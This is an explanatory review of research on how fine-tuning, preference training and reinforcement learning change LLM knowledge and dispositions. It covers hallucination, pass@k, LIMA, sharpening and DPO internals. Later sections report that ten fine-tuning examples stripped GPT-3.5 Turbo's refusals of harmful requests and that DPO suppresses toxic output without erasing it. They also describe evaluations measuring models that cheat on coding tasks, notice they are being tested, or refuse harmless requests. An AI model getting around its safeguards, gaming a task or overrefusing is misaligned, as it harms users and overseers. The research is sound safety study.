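Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied how a model learns facts it did not learn in pretraining. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short questions about people, places and works. To find out which questions the model could already answer, they put each one in ten prompts, each with four solved examples. For every prompt they took one answer at a temperature of zero and 16 at a temperature of 0.5, then sorted the questions by how often the answers were right.

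They then trained the model on one category at a time and tested it on questions about other facts. The table shows its accuracy after 50 passes through the data and at the best stopping point, which usually came after 5 to 10 passes.

| Category | Correct answers before training | Share of questions | Test accuracy, best point | Test accuracy, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always, at temperature zero | 24% | 40.5% | 40.0% |
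| MaybeKnown | Sometimes, at temperature zero | 23% | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| WeaklyKnown | Only at temperature 0.5 | 17% | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | Never | 36% | 37.5% | 25.8% |

Training on unknown facts did the most damage, mostly late in training. The model trained on them still answered 95.6% of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly at the best stopping point, but 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data.

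In mixed training sets, the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Part of the delay is simply that an improbable answer has further to rise before it becomes the most likely one. At the best stopping point the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and leaving them out of the training set made almost no difference. The harm appeared as the model learned them. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight-line formula to the results:

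test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned)

Both quantities are shares of the whole training set. If half the set is unknown facts, learning all of them lowers accuracy by about four percentage points. Accuracy also fell on types of question that were absent from training. For example, learning where places were located could cause errors about who founded a company.

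The researchers concluded that models acquire most of their factual knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use it. They tested only one model, but *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned about 95% of 8,000 unknown facts, while its accuracy on other facts it had known fell by about 15 percentage points from a peak of 93%. SFT can therefore add many facts, at least in the sense that the model can answer the questions it trained on.

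### Teaching a fact so that the model can use it

A model that has memorised one question and its answer may fail when someone words the question differently. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) therefore states each new fact in 12 phrasings during training and tests recall on three others.

Varied text also seems to be one of the best ways to teach facts. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) compares fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles with fine-tuning on synthetic study material generated from them. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the articles alone gave 16% recall and the study material gave 66%. Both runs trained on given text, so the low score reflects the form of the text more than any inability of fine-tuning to add facts. However, the articles were those associated with the test questions, and a developer who doesn't know what users will ask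 needs material on many more subjects. The researchers then generated a trillion tokens of such material for an 8-billion-parameter model.

At that scale, fine-tuning differs little from further pretraining. Further pretraining uses the same next-token loss as SFT but applies it to whole documents instead of only to answers. It usually involves far more text, much of it now rewritten documents. *LegalOne* (2026), for example, describes a family of legal models whose mid-training includes rephrased sources and worked reasoning generated from textbooks and commentaries.

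People want a model to do more with a new fact than recall it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews earlier findings that training on "A is B" does not teach a model that "B is A". A model that has learned who built the market-hall clock may be unable to say what that person built. In the paper's own experiments, the abilities to recall a fact and to recognise it emerged at different points in training, so a test of one can mislead about the other.

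*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) compares training with the simplest alternative, putting the facts in the prompt. With 542 new facts, prompting gave about 91% accuracy on questions that needed only one of them. Ordinary fine-tuning on synthetic text and questions about the same facts did no better than the best prompting method. The paper's training method, SYNAPSE, did better than prompting on questions that required more complex reasoning but was worse at recalling single facts. Nearly two thirds of the cases where prompting did better involved numbers, such as a typhoon's exact wind speed.

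These results support a narrower version of the claim that SFT adds knowledge. Training on given text can add facts, but training on a single question and answer may teach the model little more than to repeat that answer.

### Schulman's argument

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that target answers can also teach a model to make things up. The Decoder reported on the talk, and the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) explained the reasoning in more detail.

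The argument starts from the premise that pretraining stores facts in the model and SFT teaches it how to answer from them. A target that states a fact teaches the model to report stored facts if it has that fact, but to guess confidently if it doesn't, and the habit of guessing can spread to other questions. An "I don't know" target teaches the model to withhold the fact if it has it. The person writing the targets cannot see which facts the model has, and so cannot tell which target is right. Scoring the model's own answers avoids this problem, because guesses are usually wrong and score badly, while answers based on stored facts score well.

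So training on a target answer that gives the real name for the clock question could make the model more likely to invent a name when someone asks about the next town's clock.

#### Does a model either have a fact or lack it?

The division into known and unknown facts is rougher than the argument implies. In Gekhman and colleagues' data, 40% of the questions fell into the two middle categories. Even whether a fact counts as "Unknown" depends on the number of attempts, since an answer with a probability of 0.5% would be missing from all 160 random samples about 45% of the time. It also depends on how the model answers. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), models did 6.9% worse on average at recalling facts when they had to answer without written reasoning.

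The rough division is still useful. Gekhman and colleagues trained models on a single category each and stopped training at the best point. Every one of these models answered at least 95% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly and at most 1% of Unknown ones.

#### Does stating an unknown fact teach guessing?

Goldberg calls the argument provable but accepts that memorising one unfamiliar answer does no harm. Harm comes only if the model generalises from that answer, and experiments are needed to show whether it does.

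Gekhman and colleagues thought that it did, because the errors spread to unrelated types of question. Kaplan and colleagues tested another explanation, that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things. They taught a model the countries of up to a million fictional places. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. The model learned all of the new facts in both cases. Its accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points after it learned a million places with realistic names, but never by more than four points with identifiers. When the researchers made 10,000 names less and less like real ones, the drop in accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 7.2, 3.8 and 2.1.

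The proposed mechanism is that a training step that links Bergadena to Greece also links Milan to Greece, to the extent that the model represents the two places similarly. This resembles the way shared features made A rise along with B. In the main experiment, adding a KL penalty that kept the model close to a copy of itself from early in training reduced the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts.

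So interference explains much of the damage to known facts. This doesn't refute Schulman, because a habit of guessing might also spread more easily between similar names than from random identifiers to cities. More importantly, the test covered only facts that the model had known before training, and his main concern is what a model does when it doesn't know. Gekhman and colleagues cite 2024 work by Kang and colleagues, which found that a fine-tuned model's answers to unfamiliar questions resemble the answers its training data gave to unfamiliar questions. If those answers were confident names, the model can be expected to give one too.

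#### Does "I don't know" teach withholding?

Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the target answers for those facts with "I don't know". The model trained on this set answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. When trained on the original answers, it answered every question and got 43.0% right.

Wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22% of all questions, but correct answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%. The model therefore abstained on some questions it could have got right, even though the targets had trained it to abstain only on questions it had never answered correctly. Schulman's worry about withholding is justified, but the loss here was modest.

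#### Can the trainer find out what the model knows?

A labeller cannot see what the model knows, but a developer can test it by sampling answers to each question and comparing them with the correct one, then choose the target accordingly. The same experiment shows that SFT with targets chosen this way can teach a model to abstain, and longer training did not reduce the model's accuracy on the questions it answered.

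This reply works best for short questions. It took 170 model answers per question, over 15 million in total, and the results apply only to the model that gave them. Long answers are harder because they often mix correct and incorrect statements, which a developer would have to check one by one.

#### Does scoring the model's answers solve the problem?

A suitable reward can make abstaining the better choice without anyone measuring what the model knows. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c. A guess with probability q of being right earns q − c(1 − q) on average, so guessing pays only if:

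q > c / (1 + c)

If the penalty c for a wrong answer is 1, the model should answer when it has more than a 50% chance of being right. If c is 3, it should answer when that chance is more than 75%. With no penalty, guessing is always better than abstaining. For a name with a one-in-a-million chance of being right, even a penalty of 0.01 makes abstaining better.

To apply this to new questions, the model needs some internal sign of how likely it is to be right. Schulman said models seem to have one for simple questions. The model must also sometimes say "I don't know" during training, or training cannot reward that answer. Goldberg therefore suggests starting with some SFT on such answers, and notes that teaching a model not to overuse them is an open problem.

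Human feedback may not supply a suitable reward. According to The Decoder, Schulman acknowledged that reward models trained on rankings don't effectively show how much better one answer is than another, and that raters approve of answers that sound convincing. A rater who doesn't know who built the clock may well prefer an invented name to an admission that the model doesn't know. Raters therefore still need to know what is true, even though they don't need to know what the model knows.

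The argument also depends more on whether the training data reflect the model's own answers than on whether the method compares answers. Sampling from the model before SFT can produce such data too. Goldberg counts any method with an external scorer as reinforcement learning, which would include SFT on the model's own best answers. A stored pair that prefers "I don't know" to a name has the same fault as a target answer of "I don't know", because whoever wrote it did not know what the model knew.

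### Knowledge first, then behaviour

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe a pipeline that deliberately separates changing the values a model expresses from adding knowledge. Thomson Reuters and its partners wanted models for law, tax and journalism, and started from open Qwen models that were already post-trained. For the larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, they first used DPO to change its expressed values, then added knowledge through further pretraining on 200 billion tokens. About a third of the tokens came from the company's own documents and curated public ones, a third from synthetic text based on those documents, and a third from general material meant to preserve existing abilities.

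This training still damaged general abilities, so the team averaged the new model's parameters with those from before the stage. To test whether the added knowledge helped, they gave models with and without it the same amount of post-training. With strong further pretraining and a suitable average, the model did better on general tasks as well as on legal and other target tasks. Models trained more gently forgot less but also learned less, and after post-training they were no better than one that had skipped the stage.

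Chen, Parker and colleagues next used DPO to turn the new knowledge into useful behaviour, then applied reinforcement learning. They left out a separate SFT stage because they had found that SFT quickly damaged general abilities, even with broad training data. They report that the further pretraining of the large model took about 47 times as much computation as the two DPO stages after it.

This order of training does not cleanly separate knowledge from behaviour. The pretraining data already included some instructions with answers, and documents rewritten as tasks. The DPO loss also had an SFT term on the chosen answers, weighted most heavily for tasks with a strict factual answer. To build the preference pairs, the team generated questions from expert documents and collected answers from other models and from the model in training. For some of the trained model's answers, a critic with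 access to the source document gave hints as the model reasoned. A judge with access to the same document then picked the better answer. The pairs were therefore partly off-policy, so the chosen answers could add new facts.

Another set of pairs taught behaviour more directly. Models with search tools sometimes answered research questions from memory and cited invented web addresses, typically seven in a report. A simple program found these answers and paired each with a response from the same point in the task that began with a search. The chosen response contained only a search request, so it did not need to supply the missing fact. Pairing responses this way also avoids Schulman's labelling problem, because at these points the model should search whether or not it knows the answer.

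On tasks kept out of the DPO training, the two stages raised both the average score of single answers and the expected best score among several. After reinforcement learning, the finished large model averaged 78.4 on legal benchmarks, compared with 73.3 for the original Qwen model. On the general factuality benchmark it scored 73.7, below Qwen's 76.2, so the added professional knowledge did not make the model more accurate about facts in general.

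## Capability and disposition

Chen, Parker and colleagues scored Thomson in two ways, by the average of its single answers and by the expected best of several. The first score measures a disposition and the second a capability. To define them exactly, let p be the probability that one answer has some property, such as being correct or admitting ignorance, when someone asks a plain question at the usual sampling settings. That probability is the model's disposition on the prompt. Its capability is the chance of getting the property at least once under favourable conditions, which usually means many attempts. For k independent attempts, the chance is:

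pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Disposition is pass@1, and capability is pass@k for some large k, such as 256. Researchers average the result over the problems in a benchmark. A high pass@k may be useless to someone who sees only one answer, because a problem counts as solved if any of the k answers is correct, even if nobody could tell which one.

The table gives pass@k for three starting probabilities.

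| Attempts (k) | p = 0.000001 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 1% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 10% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 63% | 100% |
| 256 | 0.03% | 92% | 100% |

Suppose training raises the probability of a correct answer from 1% to 90%. If the model is allowed ten attempts, it has gained an ability that it mostly lacked. If it is allowed 256, it could nearly always produce the answer before training, and training only changed how often it does. Whether the same training counts as a new capability or a changed disposition therefore depends on k, the number of attempts allowed, and no value of k is the right one. The choice matters less at the extremes. The model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving the real clockmaker's name, so it is very unlikely to do so at any k in the table. But k has to be limited, because tokens drawn uniformly at random would eventually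 spell out a correct solution, as Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

Zhao and colleagues instead use a threshold to distinguish expansion from reshaping. They measure what share of the model's output each pair of a text so far and a next token makes up, and call the pairs above the threshold the model's "effective support". Training expands the support if it lifts new pairs above the threshold, and reshapes behaviour if it only moves probability among pairs already there. They use "support attrition" for pairs that fall below the threshold, as happens in forgetting. As with k, the classification depends on the value chosen. If a single token rises from 1% to 90% of the output, that is expansion with a threshold of 5% and reshaping with a threshold of 0.5%.

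A good prompt is the other favourable condition. A few solved examples can bring out an ability that a bare question does not. But a prompt can also supply the knowledge it is meant to test. If it includes the clockmaker's name, a correct answer shows only that the model can read the name from the prompt.

### A thousand target answers

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *LIMA* that a small number of target answers can substantially change a model's general behaviour, which suggests that target answers do more than add capabilities. They fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts and answers, with no comparisons or rewards. Three quarters of the examples came from online forums and how-to articles, and the researchers wrote most of the rest.

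Crowd workers then compared the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's answer to be as good or better 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard and 43% against GPT-4. (All three figures include ties.)

From this, Zhou and colleagues argued for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style or format to use with users. In the terms used here, later training mostly changes dispositions, and SFT is enough to do this.

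Their most direct evidence comes from conversation. The 1,000 training examples contained no multi-turn dialogues, and the researchers rated 45.2% of the model's turns excellent in ten test conversations. When they retrained the base model with 30 dialogues added to the examples, that figure rose to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Thirty dialogues can hardly teach a model to converse from scratch, so most of the ability must have come from elsewhere. Ten conversations is a small test, however.

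When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 16 times as many examples from one source, its helpfulness, as scored by ChatGPT, stayed level. Filtering the answers for quality raised the score by half a point on a six-point scale. The model also became worse at predicting held-out answers while its own answers improved, so the loss that SFT minimises was a poor guide to the disposition the researchers wanted. They therefore chose when to stop training by inspecting the model's output.

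LIMA is better evidence about disposition than about knowledge. Crowd workers comparing two helpful-looking answers may overlook a missing fact, and the study did not trace any particular ability back to pretraining. Critics also tested the hypothesis on harder tasks. Raghavendra and colleagues in 2024, and later Lambert, objected that performance on many tasks keeps improving as examples are added well beyond the first few. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues found that retraining only a model's output layer was not enough for reasoning tasks such as school mathematics. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also concludes that reasoning may not be so superficial, although much of the gap between base and chat models lies in a small set of stylistic tokens.

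### Measuring how much a model has to be told

Part of this disagreement arose because nobody had defined "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a definition based on the length of computer programs:

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given a model's parameters θ

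The program can contain a prompt, a set of training examples or changes to the parameters. On this definition, the hypothesis is that a pretrained model lets a short program do many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one. A disposition is then roughly what the model does with an empty program, and a capability is what it can be made to do with a short one.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers searched for short ones, each of which gives an upper limit on the shortest program's length. They compressed prompts and training examples with the model itself, so text to which the model already assigns high probability takes few bits.

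Without adaptation, three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A program that small holds far too little information to teach arithmetic, so the model already had the ability but did not show it when asked plain questions. A program of similar length raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard score for English-to-French translation.

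Higher scores required much longer programs. The researchers needed about 5 million bits to get the best mathematics score they could from the pretrained 7-billion-parameter model. After the model's ordinary post-training, program length made little difference beyond 10,000 bits. Reaching the same level of performance before post-training had taken hundreds of times as much information.

Post-training also raised the highest mathematics score the researchers reached with SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, from 58.4% to 82.8%. It therefore did more than expose abilities that a short program could already reach. The post-training data included training examples for this benchmark, which may explain part of both effects.

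Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer Runjin Chen's objection by showing that retraining the output layer gives programs that are neither short nor accurate, so the failure of that method doesn't rule out a short program of another kind. They come closer to conceding Raghavendra's objection, accepting that reaching the highest scores can take a lot of information. They include the target score in the definition so that this no longer counts against the hypothesis.

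When the task is narrow, program length also can't show whether the model already contained the knowledge. Twenty bits are enough to supply the clockmaker's name, which the model did not contain. The measure works for broad tasks because no 545-byte program could solve school mathematics unless the model already contained most of what was needed.

### When small changes add up

SFT can change a disposition, and training on preferences or rewards can create what amounts to a capability. Suppose a task has 20 independent steps, all of which must be right. A model that gets each step right with a probability of 0.90 completes the task about 12% of the time. Training that raises this probability to 0.99 raises the completion rate to about 82%, even though the model could already do every step and only became more reliable.

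With 256 attempts, the untrained model would almost certainly have completed this task once. The next table shows what happens with longer tasks.

| Steps | One attempt, 0.90 per step | One attempt, 0.99 per step | 256 attempts, 0.90 per step | 256 attempts, 0.99 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% | 73% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 0.7% | 100% |

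At 100 steps, the same change in reliability takes the model from almost certainly failing all 256 attempts to almost certainly succeeding at least once. A change in disposition at each step thus gives the model a new capability on the whole task. Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that changing one local choice can let a model produce whole sequences that were previously out of reach.

The reweighting formula for preference training still holds, because the complete solution always had some probability. But a trainer who rewarded only complete solutions to the 100-step task would need about 38,000 attempts, on average, to get the first success. The trainer would have to start with shorter tasks or reward individual steps. In real tasks the steps are not independent, so a model that notices and corrects its mistakes does better than the table suggests, and one whose early mistakes cause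 later ones may do worse.

### Sharpening

A model can sometimes improve by training on its own answers without outside feedback. This is puzzling because such training can't add information that the model lacks. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains the improvement as "sharpening", which means shifting the model's probability towards the answers it scores highest. The score can come from prompting the model to judge its answers, from a vote among them, or from the probability the model gives the whole answer. Sharpening helps if high-scoring answers tend to be good.

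Finding the answer with the highest score can be hard even when scoring a given answer is easy. Suppose a model starts with "The" 60% of the time and "It" 40%. "The" has three equally likely continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 0.20. "It" has only one, so that answer has a probability of 0.40. Sampling at a temperature of zero picks "The" and ends with an answer half as likely as the best one. Huang and colleagues prove that this cannot happen once the most likely answer has a probability above one half, so training only has to raise its probability past that point.

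Both SFT and RLHF can do this. The SFT version is rejection sampling with the model's own score, and the RLHF version uses that score as the reward. If the reward is log p_ref(y), the reweighting formula gives:

p*(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1, sharpening squares every probability and rescales the results. If each of the three kinds of answer to the clock question is treated as a single option, this is equivalent to using a temperature of 0.5. It raises the probability of rambling from 0.80 to 0.97 because sharpening favours the most probable answer regardless of its quality.

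The result might be different with real text, because the 0.80 is spread over many rambling passages and a short "I don't know" could easily be the single most likely text. Scoring by the probability of the whole answer favours short answers. Huang and colleagues found that this sometimes hurt results in mathematics, where GPT-3.5's short answers left out useful working.

The experiments covered seven general models, six benchmarks and a number game. Choosing the most likely of up to 50 answers beat ordinary sampling in every case, and beat sampling at a temperature of zero in many. For most combinations of model and task, 50 attempts included a correct answer to most prompts, so the models were capable of answering many more prompts correctly than they were disposed to.

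The researchers then used SFT to train two of the models on their own most likely answers. For Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, accuracy rose by 19% on hard mathematics, 12% on logic puzzles and 2% on school mathematics, relative to its starting accuracy at temperature zero. Mistral-7B gained 9% on hard mathematics, with a wide margin of error. The researchers chose these cases because selection had already worked well in them, and they reported each run at its best point, so the results show only that such gains are possible.

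Sharpening by sampling works only if the best answer appears among the samples. Huang and colleagues measure how hard this is by averaging 1 / p_ref(best answer) over prompts, and prove that in the worst case the number of samples must grow in proportion to this average. An answer with a probability of 0.01 takes about 100 samples to appear once. They also prove that reinforcement learning which deliberately explores untried answers can avoid this limit for some simple kinds of model, where the SFT version would need exponentially many samples. So even in this theory, which assumes that training adds no information, reinforcement learning can find answers that sampling would practically never produce.

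### Can reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

Reinforcement learning with a checker gives the model outside information about which answers are right. Researchers have disputed since 2025 whether this training produces new abilities or only sharpens old ones. Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models did better when allowed few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them when allowed many. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, for example, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

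The curves can cross even with only two problems. Suppose a base model solves each problem 5% of the time, and training raises the success rate to 90% on the first but lowers it to zero on the second.

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 100% | 50% |

In Yue and colleagues' data, training increased both the number of problems the model solved nearly every time and the number it never solved. On the AIME 2024 competition, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. The base model also assigned high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, so they were not a new kind of text.

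One objection is that a base model may reach the right number by luck in so many attempts. Yue and colleagues checked this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the base model solved. At least one correct answer was reached by valid reasoning on 24 of 25 such problems from GSM8K and five of six from AIME 2024. Luck is unlikely on coding problems because a program has to pass every test. A separate weakness is that their sampler discards the least likely tokens at each step, so an answer that depends on one of those tokens could never appear, however many attempts were made. This may make a sharpened model look narrower than it is.

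In the same experiments, reinforcement learning left much of the base model's capability unused. Yue and colleagues trained models with six algorithms and compared each trained model's pass@1 with the base model's pass@256. The gap was more than 40 percentage points for all six.

SFT on a stronger model's reasoning gave the opposite result. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on solutions by DeepSeek R1 outperformed its base model at every k. This result fits the simple account that target answers add capability and rewards change disposition.

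*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes one reason for the limit. Because GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its prompt, the model learns nothing from a problem when every answer fails. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, more than 99% of groups of eight answers contain only failures, so the problems that most need a new approach contribute least to training.

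#### Replies

Several researchers think that Yue and colleagues' result depends on how the models were trained. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much longer training would change the outcome. In *ProRL* (2025), an NVIDIA team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks and reported that it solved some problems that the base model failed at every attempt.

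Another reply is that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Lifan Yuan and colleagues first taught a model made-up functions that transform strings of text. Reinforcement learning on combinations of two functions then taught it to apply combinations it had not seen, including longer ones, while SFT on the same kind of problem did not. This is close to the arithmetic of long tasks, except that the model also had to learn how to chain the steps. Because the functions were invented, the base model could not have seen the combinations in pretraining, but string puzzles are very different from ordinary reasoning.

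Cai and colleagues combined SFT with GRPO. They sampled 256 answers to each problem to find the problems at the edge of a model's ability. In each round, a teacher wrote solutions to about 20 of these. The model had solved half of them only after more than 32 attempts and had not solved the other half in 256. They trained the model on the solutions in a short SFT stage, then applied GRPO, and ran this cycle three times. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, the procedure raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while GRPO without the teacher's solutions lowered it by 0.5 points.

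The second figure supports Yue and colleagues' finding on ordinary training, a year later and with partly different models. The first figure shows that very few target answers can be enough to make reinforcement learning work, but the comparison covers only the base model, plain GRPO and the full procedure, so it is unclear how much SFT would have achieved alone. Two of the three benchmarks are also single years of the AIME, with 30 problems each, so solving one more problem raises a score by more than three points.

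As of 2026, ordinary reinforcement learning seems mostly to make a model do in one attempt what the base model can do in a few hundred. Exceptions have come from longer training, tasks that build on skills the model already has, and a little outside help. "Beyond the base model" here means beyond what it can do in a few hundred or a thousand attempts, which is a practical limit rather than a logical one.

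All of these results concern rewards that a program can check, and none tests human preferences. Pass@k is hard to define for preferences because someone has to decide what counts as a success. A reward model could decide, but the answer it scores highest out of 256 may be the one that benefits most from its mistakes. The reweighting formula gives a reason to expect a similar limit when preference training uses the model's own answers. Training on stored pairs can avoid this limit, because the chosen answer may not have come from the model.

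### The cost in variety

A model that gives its best answer more often usually gives fewer different answers. Early evidence on human preferences came from *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023), which found that RLHF models handled prompts unlike the training data better than SFT models did, but produced much less varied outputs.

Pass@k at large k measures a more specific loss, the loss of correct solutions. Yue and colleagues tracked it through one training run, in which pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. When they raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, it still solved fewer problems at large k, so a general increase in certainty doesn't fully explain the loss. Raising the temperature can't restore the order in which the model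 ranked the alternatives before training.

In the same study, a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, although such a penalty might be expected to preserve variety. Sampling 32 answers per problem in training instead of eight improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

How much losing variety matters depends on the use. For the clock question, the trainer wants one kind of answer and loses little if the others disappear. Someone who wants ten ideas for a story, or who can run a program to check a hundred attempts at a proof, may be better off with the less tuned model. Variety also matters for later training, because reinforcement learning can reward only answers the model still produces.

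### What DPO changes inside a model

Training could change a model's disposition by removing whatever produces the unwanted answer, or by making the model use it less. The output alone can't show which has happened. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee and colleagues used DPO to train GPT-2, a small, old language model, to prefer harmless continuations to toxic ones, and looked inside the model.

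In each layer of such a model, many small units respond to patterns in the model's internal state. When a unit responds, it adds a fixed vector to that state, which makes certain words more likely. Lee and colleagues identified units whose vectors promote toxic words. After DPO, the model wrote much less toxic text, but these vectors had hardly changed. Small changes spread across the model had shifted its internal state away from the patterns that activate those units. When the researchers made a few of the units respond more readily, the toxic text came back.

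In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025), Yushi Yang and colleagues dispute part of this explanation. Switching off the most toxic units directly reproduced only a small part of DPO's effect. They attribute most of the reduction to slight shifts in a very large number of units, some of which promote toxic words less while others actively counteract them. Neither this study nor the earlier one found that DPO had erased the ability to write toxic text.

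If that holds more widely, preference training can make an unwanted answer rare without removing the model's ability to give it. An answer with a probability of one in 10,000 would still appear about a hundred times in a million requests. The change may also take little training to reverse. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues reported removing much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's tendency to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it on only ten examples.

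Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest applying their measure to models with public parameters, to find out how much easier a model makes a harmful task. The same idea would test how lasting a change is, by measuring the length of the shortest program that restores the old behaviour. If a model refuses a plain request but complies after a few hundred bytes of prompting or training, its disposition has changed but it has kept the capability.

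These findings do not show that the effects of SFT last longer than those of preference optimisation. Neither study of model internals shows that training on harmless target answers would erase the toxic vectors, and the ten examples that undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals were themselves used for SFT.

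## Which training stage sets a model's dispositions

Researchers who compared models at different training stages have found that some tendencies change little during SFT and much more afterwards, as expected if preference training shapes dispositions. They have found the opposite for other tendencies.

### Opinions mostly settle during SFT

*Value Drifts* tracks the opinions that models express over the course of supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. The researchers started from four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At many points in training, they sampled five answers to each of 550 questions that call for a judgement, such as whether a country should stop immigration. GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications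 by hand, with 92% agreement.

SFT changed stances early in training, and sometimes by a lot. SFT on WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, raised Llama-3-3B's average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. The probability was close to its peak within the first tenth of training. SFT on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, barely changed the same model's neutrality but raised its support for immigration by 0.15. These shifts matched the data, in which about 72% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca answers were supportive. Both datasets were made to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold particular opinions.

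The researchers then applied three kinds of preference training on the UltraFeedback dataset. PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm most closely associated with RLHF. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model and aims for a fixed margin between the two answers. The table shows how much each method changed the average probability of a supportive answer.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
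|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

DPO's small figures don't show its full effect, because it also raised opposition to immigration and to climate action by 0.10 each, while neutral answers became less common. The researchers describe all these changes as minimal. Most are much smaller than the 0.38 shift from WildChat, but SimPO's 0.27 shift on climate change is larger than the shift in support for immigration from SFT on Alpaca. So preference training on ordinary data usually changed opinions less than SFT did.

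### Gemini after SFT alone

A test on much larger models gave a similar result. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team applied Gemini's usual SFT to pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The team compared these models with the released ones, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

The tests measured how often a model refused harmless requests that looked harmful, complied with harmful ones, made the wrong choice in an ethical dilemma, noticed that it was in a test, or cheated when asked to make a program run faster. The researchers also gave the models 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users and looked for unwanted behaviour in the responses. The SFT-only models and the released ones scored about the same throughout, which the team had not expected.

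The team does not claim that this holds for other model families or for future versions of Gemini. Other models did the scoring, and many of the problems they flagged in responses to real users were probably false alarms. False alarms tend to make two models look more alike than they are, because an unreliable judge will flag both at about the same rate. The comparison shows only that Gemini's later training left these behaviours roughly as they were after SFT, so later training might still be able to change them.

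### Two cases where later training made the difference

*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) studied advice that comforts people without helping them. Suppose someone has just lost their job, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. A model fails if it offers reassurance instead of practical steps. Raters score a response by mentally deleting the purely supportive sentences and judging whether the rest answers the question.

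The developer of OLMo-2, an open family of models, released 7-billion-parameter versions from before SFT, after SFT and after DPO. Ariel and Laban tested all three on 65 scenarios in which a distressed person's situation includes a fact that rules out the obvious answer. The base and SFT models each failed on 52.3% of the scenarios, and the DPO model failed on 13.8%.

A related failure, offering solutions to people who want only sympathy, became less common mostly during SFT. So even within one model, no single stage was responsible for both tendencies.

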